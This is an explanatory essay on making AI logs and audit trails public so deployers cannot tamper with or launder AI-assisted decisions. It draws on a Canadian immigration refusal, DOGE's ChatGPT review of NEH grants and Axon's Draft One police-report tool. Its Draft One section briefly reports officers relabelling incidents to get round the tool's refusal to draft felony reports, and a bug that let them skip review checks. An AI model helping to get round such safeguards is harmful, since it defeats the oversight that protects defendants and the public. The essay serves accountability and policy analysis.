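# Public release of AI logs and audit trails as a check on powerful deployers

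## What AI logs and audit trails record, and who holds them

Organisations that run artificial intelligence (AI) systems can record which model ran, what it received, what it produced and who approved the result. These records are called logs and audit trails. When someone disputes a decision that an AI system helped to make, they are often the only evidence of how the decision came about, and the organisation whose conduct is in dispute usually holds them. Under a proposal called public release, the law would require these records to be published.

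A recent immigration refusal in Canada shows which records matter. In February 2026, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) refused permanent residence to Kémy Adé, a French researcher on the immunology of ageing who was working at McMaster University. Powell (2026) recounts in *When AI gets it wrong*, drawing on the Toronto Star's reporting, that the department said her duties did not match the work experience she claimed, but listed duties that were not hers, including wiring control circuits and building robot panels. The letter carried a notice that the department had used generative AI in processing the application. According to the notice, as relayed in Slashdot's *Canada's Immigration Rejected Applicant Based On AI-Invented Job Duties*, an officer had verified everything the AI generated, and the AI had neither made nor recommended the decision. Adé's lawyer asked how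 anyone could have read that description and believed it fitted his client. The department reopened the file.

The most obvious explanation is that the model invented the duties. Moving2Canada (2026), an immigration-advice site, suggests instead that the department assessed Adé under a different occupation code from the one on her application, so the duties could not have matched hers. A model might have made that mistake, or a clerk might have picked the wrong code before any model ran. An investigator would need seven records to tell which of these happened.

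| Record | What it could settle in Adé's case |
|---|---|
| Model version | Which model, in which release, processed the file, and whether the same release handled other refusals |
| System prompt (standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message) | Whether the department asked for a summary, a comparison with an occupation code or a recommendation |
| Input | Whether the model received her own reference letters, someone else's documents or the wrong code |
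| Output | Whether the wiring and the robot panels first appear in the model's text or in an officer's |
| Tool calls (requests that a model sends to other software, such as a database search) | Whether the model looked up an occupation, and which one |
| Human approval | Who verified the text, when, and whether that person altered any of it |
| Later changes | Whether anyone has since changed the model, the instructions or the file, and on whose authority |

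A log is an automatic, time-stamped record of events in an AI system, such as inputs, outputs, tool calls and settings. In Adé's case, it might have one line for when the model received her documents and another for when it returned its text. A transcript is the full text of one session, or of one run by an agent, an AI system that carries out a task over many steps. It includes the actions taken and, if the organisation keeps it, the chain of thought. The chain of thought is the reasoning text a model writes before it answers or acts. An audit trail is a chronological record that links technical events to the people who approved or changed something. It would link the description of Adé's duties to the officer who verified it and to the official who approved the tool for use.

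The provider is the organisation that develops and supplies a model or system. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system, here IRCC. If IRCC bought its tool from a company, that company is the provider; if IRCC built the tool itself, IRCC is both provider and deployer.

### Who holds the records

Adé had a letter. The department or its suppliers control the machines that produced the rest of the evidence, where software combines the instructions and documents, sends them to the model and stores the output. Someone who talks to an AI system directly, such as a customer using a bank's chatbot, has little more evidence. She can take a screenshot of the conversation, but it won't show the model version, the system prompt, the settings or, usually, the tool calls. The bank can dispute the screenshot because anyone can edit an image, and the bank holds the record that would settle the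 dispute. A provider that runs the model on its own servers may also keep logs, and may know of a version change before the bank does, but the customer has no more access to the provider's logs than to the bank's.

Canada uses an older kind of automation, triage software, to sort visitor visa applications before an officer opens them. *Is This Not Enough?* (2026), a University of Toronto study, compared the immigration department's published impact assessment of the software with applicants' discussions on Reddit. The assessment emphasized transparency and safeguards, while applicants pieced together the reasons for decisions from one another's results. Lawyers with access to their clients' files learn little more. In New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*, lawyer Yameena Ansari reported that the files contain no simple notation of whether automated triage played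 a role.

The department's statements are hard to reconcile without the records. IRCC told New Canadian Media that officers may not use generative AI when they decide an application. That seems inconsistent with Adé's letter, unless "deciding" excludes preparing the file. It may well, since the department also confirmed for Alota, in *AI is reshaping both sides of Canada's immigration fraud battle*, that it uses AI and analytics to generate summaries for officers. In November 2024 the government had told Parliament (openparliament.ca, 2024) that IRCC used no external generative AI tools, such as ChatGPT, to support decisions on applications. The department may have dropped that policy since, or it may have built its own tool, and a dated record of changes would show which.

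A right to written reasons is of limited help. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC 2026) notes that in the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give refused applicants specific reasons, whether or not they use AI. Those reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered. But Adé's reasons were specific too, and she caught the error only because she knows her own job. A borrower whose lender cites a short credit history can check how long it is, but someone has to look at the lender's records to find out whether it counted against her.

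In one American case, outsiders did get the records. In April 2025 the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal funding agency, terminated more than 1,400 grants. Staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting project, had put grant descriptions into ChatGPT and asked whether each one related "at all to DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), asking for a yes or no and a reason in under 120 characters. *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026) reports that for a study of the plastics industry's influence on city policy, the model's whole analysis was "#DEI". Scholarly associations sued and won in the US District Court for the Southern District of New York (*American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, 2026).

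According to the law firm Sidley's *When "The Devil Made Me Do It" Is Not a Defense* (2026), the court relied heavily on the prompts and outputs to reconstruct how staff had chosen which grants to terminate. It noted that there was no example of a person reading the model's rationale, disagreeing and acting differently. A log of approvals alone would not have shown this, because every termination was approved. The government, which was the defendant, held the ChatGPT material, the best evidence in the case, but did not produce it at first. When it did, the judge found that the material confirmed earlier misrepresentations to the court and the lack of a good-faith search.

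### A framework for audit trails

Many organisations could not produce a coherent record even if they wanted to. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) observe in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* that the facts an investigator needs are often scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads, if anyone recorded them at all. They propose a single chronological trail for systems built on large language models, the kind of model behind ChatGPT. Cryptography would make the trail tamper-evident, meaning that a reader could detect later changes.

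The trail follows a model through five stages:

- Pretraining, the first and largest round of training. The trail records the sources and licences of the data, the training configuration and the decision to release the model.
- Selection of a base model by an organisation that wants to build on it. The entries fix the exact version, the permitted and excluded uses and the person responsible.
- Adaptation and evaluation. Some organisations retrain the model on their own data and others only write prompts for it or connect it to tools. Either way the trail keeps each version, along with what the organisation tested and which limitations it knew of at sign-off.
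- Deployment. An auditor should be able to tell which version was live, where, with which prompts and settings, and who had the power to change it or roll it back.
- Monitoring and incident response. Here the trail covers use, periodic checks, complaints, who handled them and what they decided.

Most entries come from software. A training program logs when a run starts or when it saves a copy of the model, and a live service logs when its configuration changes or a safety filter fires. People write the remaining entries, for which Ojewale and colleagues provide three types. An approval authorises a dataset, a version or a wider rollout. A risk waiver permits a departure from the normal controls for a set time or scope. An attestation states that something is true, for instance that an evaluation is complete. Each of these three types lists its owner, the reason for it, the systems it applies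 to, any conditions and the supporting documents.

These human entries go into the same sequence as the technical ones because neither kind is much use alone. A configuration log can show when a prompt changed but not who wanted the change. An approval in someone's email may refer to a version that never went live. When both kinds of entry are in one sequence and share identifiers for the model and deployment, an auditor can see whether the approval came before the change and covered it. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that rules for high-risk uses could require this order, so that a deployment counts as complete only if an approval covering it came first.

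Ojewale and colleagues apply the idea to an invented bank whose chatbot recommends a mortgage that the bank's underwriters later find unsuitable for the customer. From the trail, investigators could see which version was serving customers that day, which prompt template was active and who had authorised the rollout. Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that the trail establishes the sequence of events but not their cause, so investigators would still have to interview staff and analyse other logs to learn why the customer got bad advice.

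Ojewale and colleagues built a prototype, a small open-source Python library, that implements part of this design. A developer adds a few lines to a training script, and the library then writes events to a file in which each entry depends on the one before. A second component logs requests to a running model. A command-line tool lets a risk officer enter approvals, waivers and attestations without touching the application's code, and a checking function reports the first entry that fails to match. This is good evidence that the technical part takes little work to build. The researchers report no trial in a working organisation and no measurement of the load on a busy service, and they leave it to future field experiments to test whether having a trail changes anyone's behaviour.

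To protect privacy, the prototype records a model's requests and responses mainly as hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from the text, with an optional brief preview. Fuller logs stay elsewhere under stricter access. In a case like Adé's, the trail could therefore show that a model answered at a certain minute and that an officer approved the result soon after, but it would not show the invented duties. The approval entry contains whatever the officer typed and proves that someone signed, which IRCC had already asserted in its letter.

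### Five degrees of disclosure

Ojewale and colleagues designed their audit trail for an organisation's own reviewers and for auditors with permission to see it. They ask who should control access but don't propose publishing it. "Transparency" in this area can mean any of five arrangements, which differ in who can see what.

- Keeping the record. The deployer stores it and nobody else sees it. Everything further depends on this, and the law sometimes requires it.
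- Showing it to a regulator or a court. The NEH's opponents obtained the ChatGPT material this way, through the exchange of evidence before judgment. Someone has to sue or investigate first, and the deployer makes the initial search.
- Showing it to an auditor, an outside examiner who may see what the public cannot. In the scheme of Ojewale and colleagues the organisation exports a selection of events for inspection, and the trail can log who inspected what.
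- Publishing a summary. Canada's impact assessment of its visa triage software is one. Anyone can read it, but the deployer wrote it, and it describes the system in general and no single decision.
- Publishing the record itself. In March 2026 ACLS (2026), the American Council of Learned Societies, which was the lead plaintiff, put selected evidence from the NEH case online. It includes a spreadsheet of DOGE's review of the grants, and ACLS has also posted termination notices and videos of sworn testimony.

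An earlier item on this list can reveal more than a later one. An auditor with the full transcript of Adé's file would learn far more about it than the public would from any summary. Publication also reaches readers whom neither the deployer nor a regulator has picked, including people who do not yet know that a decision affected them. The NEH spreadsheets reached such readers eleven months after the terminations, and only because the plaintiffs had the means to sue.

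The proposal would legally require companies and governments that run powerful AI systems to publish their systems' logs and audit trails, so that anyone could look for tampering and trace a decision to the people who made it. Independent auditors would also have access to records, systems and staff that are closed to the public, and other specialists would review deployed systems and raise objections that the deployer must answer.

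## Tampering and laundering by those who run AI systems

Whoever controls the only record of a decision can mislead people about it by tampering or laundering. Tampering means altering, deleting, inventing or selectively keeping records, or secretly changing the system they describe. Laundering means passing a decision, text or record through an AI system or a review to hide where it came from. Laundering can leave every log intact, because the deployer misleads people through false claims about who made the decision, wrote the text or checked the system.

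### Five ways to tamper

In Ojewale and colleagues' story about a mortgage chatbot, the bank reviews the chatbot's mistake honestly. But a manager who wanted to hide the bad advice could do any of five things.

- Edit a record. She changes the logged answer from "this mortgage suits you" to "this mortgage may suit you". A copy outside her control would expose her, such as the customer's screenshot or the model provider's own log.
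- Delete it. She removes the conversation. If the log numbers its entries, there is now a gap. If it doesn't, the provider's bill may still include a request for which the bank has no entry.
- Invent one. She writes an approval for the chatbot's rollout and dates it three months back. The supposed signatory may deny it, or the approval may name a model version that did not exist on that date.
- Keep only the favourable ones. She hands over forty conversations in which the chatbot gave sound advice, all of them genuine. An examiner needs a total from somewhere else, such as the web server's count of sessions, to learn that there were four thousand.
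- Change the system without recording the change. She has an engineer rewrite the chatbot's instructions the night before the risk team tests it. Dated copies of the instructions would expose this, as would old answers that the new version no longer gives.

Checking that records are genuine cannot reveal that a deployer kept only some of them, because every record it kept will pass. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty with training data. An outsider can try to test whether a company used the samples it disclosed, but can hardly establish that the company disclosed everything without knowing what else to look for.

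Someone can secretly change the system without access to the log. In another invented case from Ojewale and colleagues, clinics use an AI tool to draft visit notes, and months later a safety office notices that patients with abnormal test results are getting late follow-up. The office needs to know which version and prompt templates were active at each visit. If nobody kept that history, the office couldn't tell an engineer's forgotten emergency fix from a cover-up.

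The manager is hypothetical, but people have changed live systems outside their company's approval process. In 2025, this happened to the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. The NEH grant case is a documented example of a different problem, withholding. The ChatGPT records were good evidence once the government handed them over.

### Three ways to launder

An organisation can blame an AI model for a human decision. For example, an agency that wants to cut a programme can have a model score it, then present the cut as the model's finding. The NEH terminations come close to this. DOGE staff chose the question and how short ChatGPT's answer had to be, though the resulting "yes" looks like a fact about a grant. The prompt and the name of whoever wrote it are the evidence that exposes this kind of laundering.

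An organisation can also present machine text as human testimony. People trust a doctor's note or a police report because they think a person saw what it describes. A healthcare worker told California legislators that an AI system had labelled an HIV-positive patient an intravenous drug user after the patient mentioned pine needles in the yard. The account appears in *SB 524* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the state's bill on AI-written police reports. If a doctor signs such a note, later readers will think the doctor observed the drug use. The model's first draft would show where the claim came from.

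An organisation can use a flattering explanation or a friendly audit to make a system look more ethical than it is. Ulrich Aïvodji and colleagues introduced the word "fairwashing" in a 2019 machine-learning paper of that name, to mean promoting the false impression that a model respects some ethical value. They wrote software to show how a company could do it. The software searches for a short list of if-then rules that reproduces most of an unfair model's decisions but scores better on a measure of fairness. A lender could publish the rules as its explanation while still using the unfair model to decide on loans. To detect this, an examiner would compare the rules with the model's actual decisions and look closely at the applicants for whom they differ.

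Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu used the term "audit-washing" in the title of a 2022 paper for the German Marshall Fund, a think tank, though the word may be older. They warned that an audit can provide an excuse for the harm it should have uncovered if there are no clear standards for who audits, what they examine and how. The most useful evidence of audit-washing is often the auditor's contract, which shows who paid, which questions were off limits and who could edit the findings. Even an honest auditor can be fooled, since experiments have shown that a company can give auditors better answers than it gives customers.

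The term "transparency-washing" refers to laundering through disclosure itself. Shen and colleagues cite the legal scholar Monika Zalnieriute's argument that transparency-washing serves large technology companies by creating an illusion of substantive change. They also describe an "enforcement gap" between what companies must disclose and any mechanism to ensure its accuracy. A law requiring companies to publish their logs could have the same gap.

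### Police reports written by Draft One

The best-documented dispute over using machine-written text as testimony concerns Draft One, made by the police-equipment company Axon. Fresno's police department uses it, according to KVPR's *New state law requires additional safeguards when police use generative AI* (2025). Draft One uses a variant of ChatGPT to turn the audio from an officer's body camera into a draft report. It does not use the video, so it leaves bracketed gaps for what the officer saw. The officer edits the draft, types his name under a statement that he has reviewed it, and pastes the text into the department's records system.

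In July 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, published an investigation based on user manuals and on emails, reports and software settings it obtained from police departments. It found that Draft One did not save the first draft or any later version, and that the draft disappeared when the officer closed the window. If the final report contained a falsehood, the only way to find out whether the officer or the model had introduced it was to ask the officer.

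Axon's audit logs recorded little more than that an officer had requested a draft, signed the statement or changed the settings. EFF found no way to export a list of all the reports written with Draft One. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF they could not produce such a list. The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office could, because it required a disclosure in each report and could search for the words "draft one". It found more than 3,000 reports from about four months.

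Axon had not answered EFF's request for clarification when EFF published. In an earlier recorded discussion aimed at police customers, Axon's product manager for generative AI had said that not storing the original draft was "by design", because the company did not want to "create more disclosure headaches" for customers and prosecutors. A colleague added that nobody expects an officer with a word processor to save every draft. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) gives a more ordinary reason for keeping the text only in the officer's browser, which is to prevent copies of reports from accumulating outside the department's records system.

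EFF, which campaigns against AI-written police reports, is inferring motive when it claims that Axon set out to frustrate audits. The product manager's remark supports that inference fairly well, and the concern about stray copies doesn't rule it out. EFF also has the stronger case in the word-processor argument. Unlike a report an officer writes alone, a Draft One report has two authors, and the first draft is the only record of what the machine wrote before the officer edits it.

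EFF documented the missing drafts and one failure of the safeguards. Axon had told the police in Frederick, Colorado, about a bug that let officers bypass, at least three times, the features meant to stop them from submitting drafts unread. EFF also fears that an officer caught in a lie will blame the AI for writing it and face milder consequences, but its investigation describes no case of this.

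### What California's SB 524 requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 524 on 10 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Law on Law Enforcement Agencies and Artificial Intelligence (SB 524)*. The California Public Defenders Association sponsored it, and organisations of police chiefs and officers opposed it. The table compares the product Axon describes in its May 2026 guide with the enacted text, which AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, reproduces in *California SB 524*.

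| Question about a report | What SB 524 requires | What Draft One does |
|---|---|---|
| Did AI help to write it? | A label that names the program, on each page or in the text | Can add a header or footer, which the officer can delete; the request stays in the audit trail |
| Who used the AI, and on which recordings? | An audit trail, for as long as the agency keeps the report | Logs the user and the recordings |
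| What did the AI write first? | The agency must keep the first draft as long as the report | Saves it if the agency turns on a setting that is off by default |
| What did the officer change? | Nothing beyond the first draft and the final report | Does not save edited versions |
| What did the officer tell the AI? | Nothing | Logs that the officer added details, but not the words |

The label must include the sentence "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence." The officer must also sign to confirm that he has reviewed the report and that its facts are true. The law does not require anyone to publish the draft or the audit trail, and its text sets no penalty. Under the law, a draft is not an officer's statement, which presumably makes it harder for a defence lawyer to confront an officer with the draft as an earlier version of his account.

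The legislature weakened the audit-trail requirement before passing the bill. The version that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered in July 2025 required the program itself to maintain the trail, but the enacted law gives that job to the police agency. The California Legislature's *SB 524* (2025), an analysis for the final Senate vote, lists narrower audit-trail requirements among the Assembly's amendments.

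Still, the law seems to have changed the product. EFF had predicted that Draft One could not comply, because Axon had built it not to keep drafts. Axon then scheduled an optional retention feature for December 2025 and attributed it to new legislation. So Axon had chosen not to keep drafts, though it was technically able to. Axon has also added a department-wide usage report, which addresses another of EFF's complaints.

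The draft saved under SB 524 is less useful than EFF understood it to be for showing judges, defence lawyers and auditors which parts of a report the officer wrote. Officers can now type or dictate extra details before Draft One writes anything, and the model works them into its text. If the first draft states that a suspect reached for his waistband, and nobody mentions this on the recording, the officer may have typed it or the model may have invented it. Axon does not store what the officer typed, and SB 524 does not require a record of it.

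The signature requirement also has a gap, because officers can copy up to half the draft out of Draft One, in pieces of 250 characters, before the software asks them to sign. The audit trail does show when an officer relabels an incident to get round Draft One's default refusal to write reports about felonies or arrests, because it records both the refused attempt and the relabelled one.

### Hard cases

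Some changes to records are innocent, and a definition of tampering that included them would be useless. A change is more likely to be tampering if the remaining record would mislead a reader and the person who made the change knew it would.

Lawful redaction is clearly acceptable if it is visible. A black bar shows readers that something is missing, whereas removing a sentence and closing the gap hides the change. When an agency seals part of an incident and redacts the report, Axon's Draft One deletes the whole original draft unless someone has downloaded it first. Axon plans for the audit trail to show the deletion, so this hides little about what happened to the draft. But the deletion destroys more than the redaction covers, and a California agency that kept the report without the draft would apparently violate SB 524.

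Routine deletion for privacy is also innocent if the schedule was set in advance and applies equally to favourable and unfavourable records. Draft One can automatically delete drafts along with the recordings they were based on, and Axon advises agencies not to use this setting if they must keep reports for longer. An agency that ignores the advice may be breaking the law through carelessness. An administrator who turns the setting on because a defence lawyer has asked for a draft is tampering, and the logged date of the change would be evidence against him. By the same test, Axon's original design was not tampering, because it discarded every draft, whichever side the draft might have helped, and Axon told its customers so. But the design made laundering very hard to detect.

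A record can be false without anyone having tampered with it. A transcript may contain a misheard word, or a server's clock may be wrong. But someone who corrects the mistake by quietly overwriting it has edited the record, however good the reason. Adding a dated correction beside the original entry avoids this problem.

The hardest case is an official who follows AI advice without saying so. If she read the file, weighed the advice and agreed with it, the decision is hers, much as if she had asked a colleague. Her silence may break a disclosure rule, but it doesn't misrepresent who made the decision. If she would have signed anything the model recommended, she is laundering a machine's decision by presenting it as her own. One file will rarely show which of these happened, but a pattern across many files might. Ojewale and colleagues want their imaginary clinics to know how often doctors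 accepted the tool's suggestions with minimal edits, and in the NEH case the court noted that nobody had ever disagreed with the model. SB 524 covers systems that draft a report from camera recordings or dictation, so a police officer who asks a chatbot whether he has grounds for an arrest and then writes the report himself doesn't have to mention the chatbot.

### Why power matters

If a customer forges a screenshot of a bank chatbot's answer, the bank can check it against its own log, but there may be nobody who can check whether the bank has altered that log.

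Whoever controls the records has the first advantage, and that is not always the deployer. In August 2024 a Politico reporter asked the Frederick police for reports written with Axon's Draft One, and the department struggled to find them. An Axon representative first replied that there was no filter for such reports, but later exported the data, explaining that Axon tracked them internally. Axon's *FAQ* (2025) describes a programme that uses a language model to compare AI drafts with the reports officers submitted, so that Axon can improve the product, though police agencies can opt out. As of June 2025, Axon planned to keep summaries of the edits for up to seven years, while defendants had no comparable way to learn what an officer had changed.

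Contracts and laws determine who else may see the records. SB 524 bars vendors from sharing what an agency gives them, except for the agency's own purposes or under a court order. This protects the people in the recordings, some of whom are victims or bystanders, but a vendor that noticed a pattern of false reports could not simply give the underlying material to a researcher or a defence lawyer.

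A reviewer's access to records depends on whether the reviewer can refuse something the deployer needs. According to EFF, prosecutors in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, told the police that they would not accept reports written with AI help. They could insist because the police need prosecutors to bring cases. Defendants lack that leverage, so they have to ask for the AI draft, perhaps through a court, and outside California they may find that the department never turned on the setting that saves it.

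## What the law requires and what proposals would add

A defendant who wants to see the AI draft of a police report needs a law that makes someone keep the draft and hand it over. Several AI laws now do part of this by requiring companies and public bodies to keep records, give regulators access to them, or publish a summary. None of the laws in the table below requires anyone to publish logs.

The EU's AI Act requires logging for "high-risk" systems. These include systems that rank job applicants, score borrowers, assess visa applications or serve as safety parts of regulated products such as lifts. California's SB 53 covers "frontier" developers, which train the largest and most capable models, and puts most of its duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

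| Rule | Who must record what | For how long | Who else may see it | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, logs (Articles 12, 19 and 26) | Providers build automatic logging into high-risk systems; providers and deployers keep the logs they control | At least six months | Regulators | Nothing |
| EU AI Act, technical documentation (Articles 18 and 74) | Providers describe how they built and tested the system | Ten years | Regulators | Nothing |
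| EU AI Act, biometric searches of recorded footage (Article 26) | Police note each use in the case file | The article sets no period | Regulators on request, without sensitive operational data | Nothing |
| EU database (Article 71) | Providers and public bodies register high-risk systems | The article sets no period | Regulators see the restricted entries | General descriptions, except in policing, migration and border control |
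| California SB 53 | Large frontier developers write a safety framework, assess catastrophic risks and report serious incidents | Five years for the unredacted text of anything published with redactions | The state's Office of Emergency Services | The framework and a report on each new model |

### Logging in the European Union

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The European Commission's online copy, *Article 12*, lists three purposes for the logs: identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring a system after it goes on the market, and letting deployers monitor how it runs.

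Providers mostly decide which events to log for those purposes. The article lists specific records only for systems that identify people at a distance by their faces or other bodily features. Their logs must show when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, what input led to a match and who verified the result. For an immigration tool, Article 12 names none of the seven records that would explain Kémy Adé's refusal. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping*, a guide to the article, confirms that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record.

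*Article 19* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires providers to keep the logs for at least six months, and *Article 26* (European Commission) requires the same of deployers. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change the period. Article 18 requires providers to keep their technical documentation for ten years. A regulator investigating a three-year-old decision could therefore read how the provider designed the system, but might find no logs from the day of the decision.

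Keeping logs for six months is long enough for someone who complains at once. The scholarly associations that challenged the NEH's grant terminations sued quickly, and a lawsuit normally obliges the other side to preserve evidence. But in Ojewale and colleagues' clinic example, the problem was discovered only after months, and by then the clinic could lawfully have deleted its earliest logs.

The duty also covers only logs under the organisation's control. If a hospital uses a model on the provider's servers, the provider may control all the detailed logs and the hospital almost none. Flux Point Studios, a vendor in this market, warns that a system often outlives the contract with the supplier that stores its logs. A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes how a company could also try to hide who the provider is by splitting development among several entities. According to the post, this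 would probably achieve little, because the Act's test is who actually controls the system.

Regulators can see far more than the public. The European Commission's *Article 74* gives national market surveillance authorities full access to a provider's documentation and to the data used to train and test the system, as far as their tasks require. They can demand source code only if they need it to judge compliance and other methods have failed or proved insufficient. Article 21 lets them request the logs. They must keep what they obtain confidential, and the European Commission's *Recital 167* lists the interests this protects, including trade secrets, national security and criminal proceedings. According to the Oxford post, trade-secret claims can also hamper regulators.

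People affected by a decision get less information. A deployer must tell them that it is using a high-risk system to make or assist decisions about them, and Article 86 gives many of them a right to an explanation of the system's role. Like Adé's letter, that explanation is the deployer's own account.

The European Commission's *Article 71* provides for a searchable database of high-risk systems, which is the Act's main way of informing the public. Providers register their systems, public bodies register their use of them, and the entries describe what each system is for. The public cannot read the section that covers policing, migration and border control, so a European in Adé's position could not look up the tool that processed her application.

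That tool might also escape the logging duty. Article 6 exempts a system that only does preparatory work for an assessment, unless it profiles people. The Canadian department's notice stated that AI had neither made nor recommended the decision, and a European supplier could claim the exemption in similar words. A European version of DOGE's grant review would probably fall outside the high-risk list, which covers public benefits and essential services but doesn't mention research grants. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows that the Act also excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, including those of some of the most powerful deployers.

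The logging duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, credit and immigration. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that came into force in July 2026, moved the date to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For AI inside regulated products, the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2028. Most systems put on the market before their start date will be exempt until their makers significantly change the design.

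The database has a different starting date, 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 71*. But *Digital Omnibus AI*, a summary by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, notes that the postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which include the rules on what counts as high-risk. Until those rules apply, presumably little has to be registered.

### Does Article 12 require tamper-evident logs?

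Some vendors of logging software present tamper-evident records as the way to comply with Article 12. TensorTrail's *EU AI Act Article 12*, for example, offers "immutable audit traces" with cryptographic checks.

The article contains no such requirement. It doesn't mention tampering, integrity, hashes or signatures, and a deployer that kept its logs in a file any manager could edit would not breach its wording. *EU AI Act Article 12 takes effect August 2* (2026), a post that explains the logging duty to software developers, states that the Act defines no technical standard for automatic recording. The Omnibus has since postponed the deadline in the post's title by sixteen months.

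There are good reasons to buy tamper-evident logging software, but Article 12 as written doesn't oblige anyone to. Vendors can argue that the article requires traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system, and that a police or immigration system isn't very traceable if its owner can rewrite the log undetected. A court or a future technical standard might adopt this reading. The Act's cybersecurity article supports the vendors less, because it requires resistance to unauthorised third parties, and a bank manager who edits the bank's own log is not a third party. The Act also provides for fines for giving regulators incorrect or misleading information. This should deter some forgery, but regulators have to detect the forgery first, which is difficult without tamper-evident logs.

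### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, was the first American law on the safety of frontier models, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). A large frontier developer must publish a framework explaining how it handles catastrophic risks and, according to ZwillGen (2025), update it every year. It must also publish a transparency report on each new model. Risk assessments and reports of critical safety incidents go to the state through channels set up by the Office of Emergency Services (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*). The law exempts the incident reports from California's public-records act.

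SB 53's redaction rule would suit published logs. A company may redact trade secrets and details whose release would endanger security, but it must describe and justify what it removed, as far as it safely can. It must also keep the full text for five years, so an investigator can later check whether the justification was true.

The reports cover a model's general risks and would help little in an individual case. A developer could comply fully, and still nobody outside the immigration department would learn why the department refused Adé. The same is true of AB 2013, an earlier California law that requires developers of generative AI to post documentation about their training data, according to CalMatters' digest of state bills.

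New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows the same pattern as SB 53. Large developers must publish their safety plans and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. Illinois has also developed a frontier-model measure, SB 315.

Two more California laws deal with auditors. Governor Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026, according to *SB 813* on the legislative tracker GovBuddy. The law creates a class of "independent verification organizations" that can examine AI models. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes two kinds of audit, one that checks a system against state law and another that checks it against an advanced safety standard. The state must certify the first organisations by 1 January 2028, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article posted by the office of the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney. AB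 1405, which Newsom signed on the same day, creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, CIO Dive reports.

These laws should make it harder to pass off a friendly consultant's report as an audit, but they don't require companies to give auditors access. Senator McNerney's office calls SB 813 a voluntary framework, so a company that doesn't want to show its logs to a certified organisation can decline to hire one.

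### Bills in Congress

Three House members from both parties unveiled the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act (H.R. 8094) in March 2026. It would mainly direct the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection agency, to decide what the developers of the largest models must disclose to the public. Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* (2026) quotes one sponsor, Don Beyer, as saying that companies should not have to give away their "secret sauce" but that the public should have some insight into how they train and test their models. The bill would not reveal how a deployer used a model, such as what the NEH asked OpenAI's ChatGPT.

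Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told Bloomberg Government that the bill would standardise what companies now publish by choice. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the FTC, suggested that companies might be wary of the agency's rule-making while critics accuse it of politicisation. Joshua Levine of the Foundation for American Innovation, a centre-right think tank, thought the bill would mainly create new grounds for suing AI companies. If he is right, that might count in the bill's favour for someone who wants a check on powerful deployers, since the public has the NEH records only because somebody sued.

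In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The draft would let auditors see more than the public. Every six months, licensed auditors would examine each developer with a frontier model and more than $500 million in revenue. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that these auditors would have full access to company records, personnel and systems. The public would get the company's safety plan and, before each new release, an account of the risks the company had assessed, what it found and how it responded. Regulators would receive reports of critical incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life or safety were in imminent danger, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation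 Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

The draft would also have removed one kind of disclosure, summaries of training data. It would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build models, and Trahan's office named AB 2013, the California law on these summaries, among the laws affected. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites lawyers at DLA Piper who thought the draft's duties on developers drew on the measures in California, New York and Illinois.

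The sponsors later divided the draft into separate bills. Its safety rules went into the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Obernolte introduced on 23 July. *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026) describes requirements for model cards (published descriptions of a model), risk plans, independent audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) explains that companies that only use AI tools built by others would have the lightest duties. That makes sense for a bill about catastrophic risk, because the developer is best placed to find out whether a model can help make a weapon. But the records that would explain a particular decision are usually held by the organisation using the model, such as a bank, a benefits office or a police department, and the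 bill would put the lightest duties on these organisations.

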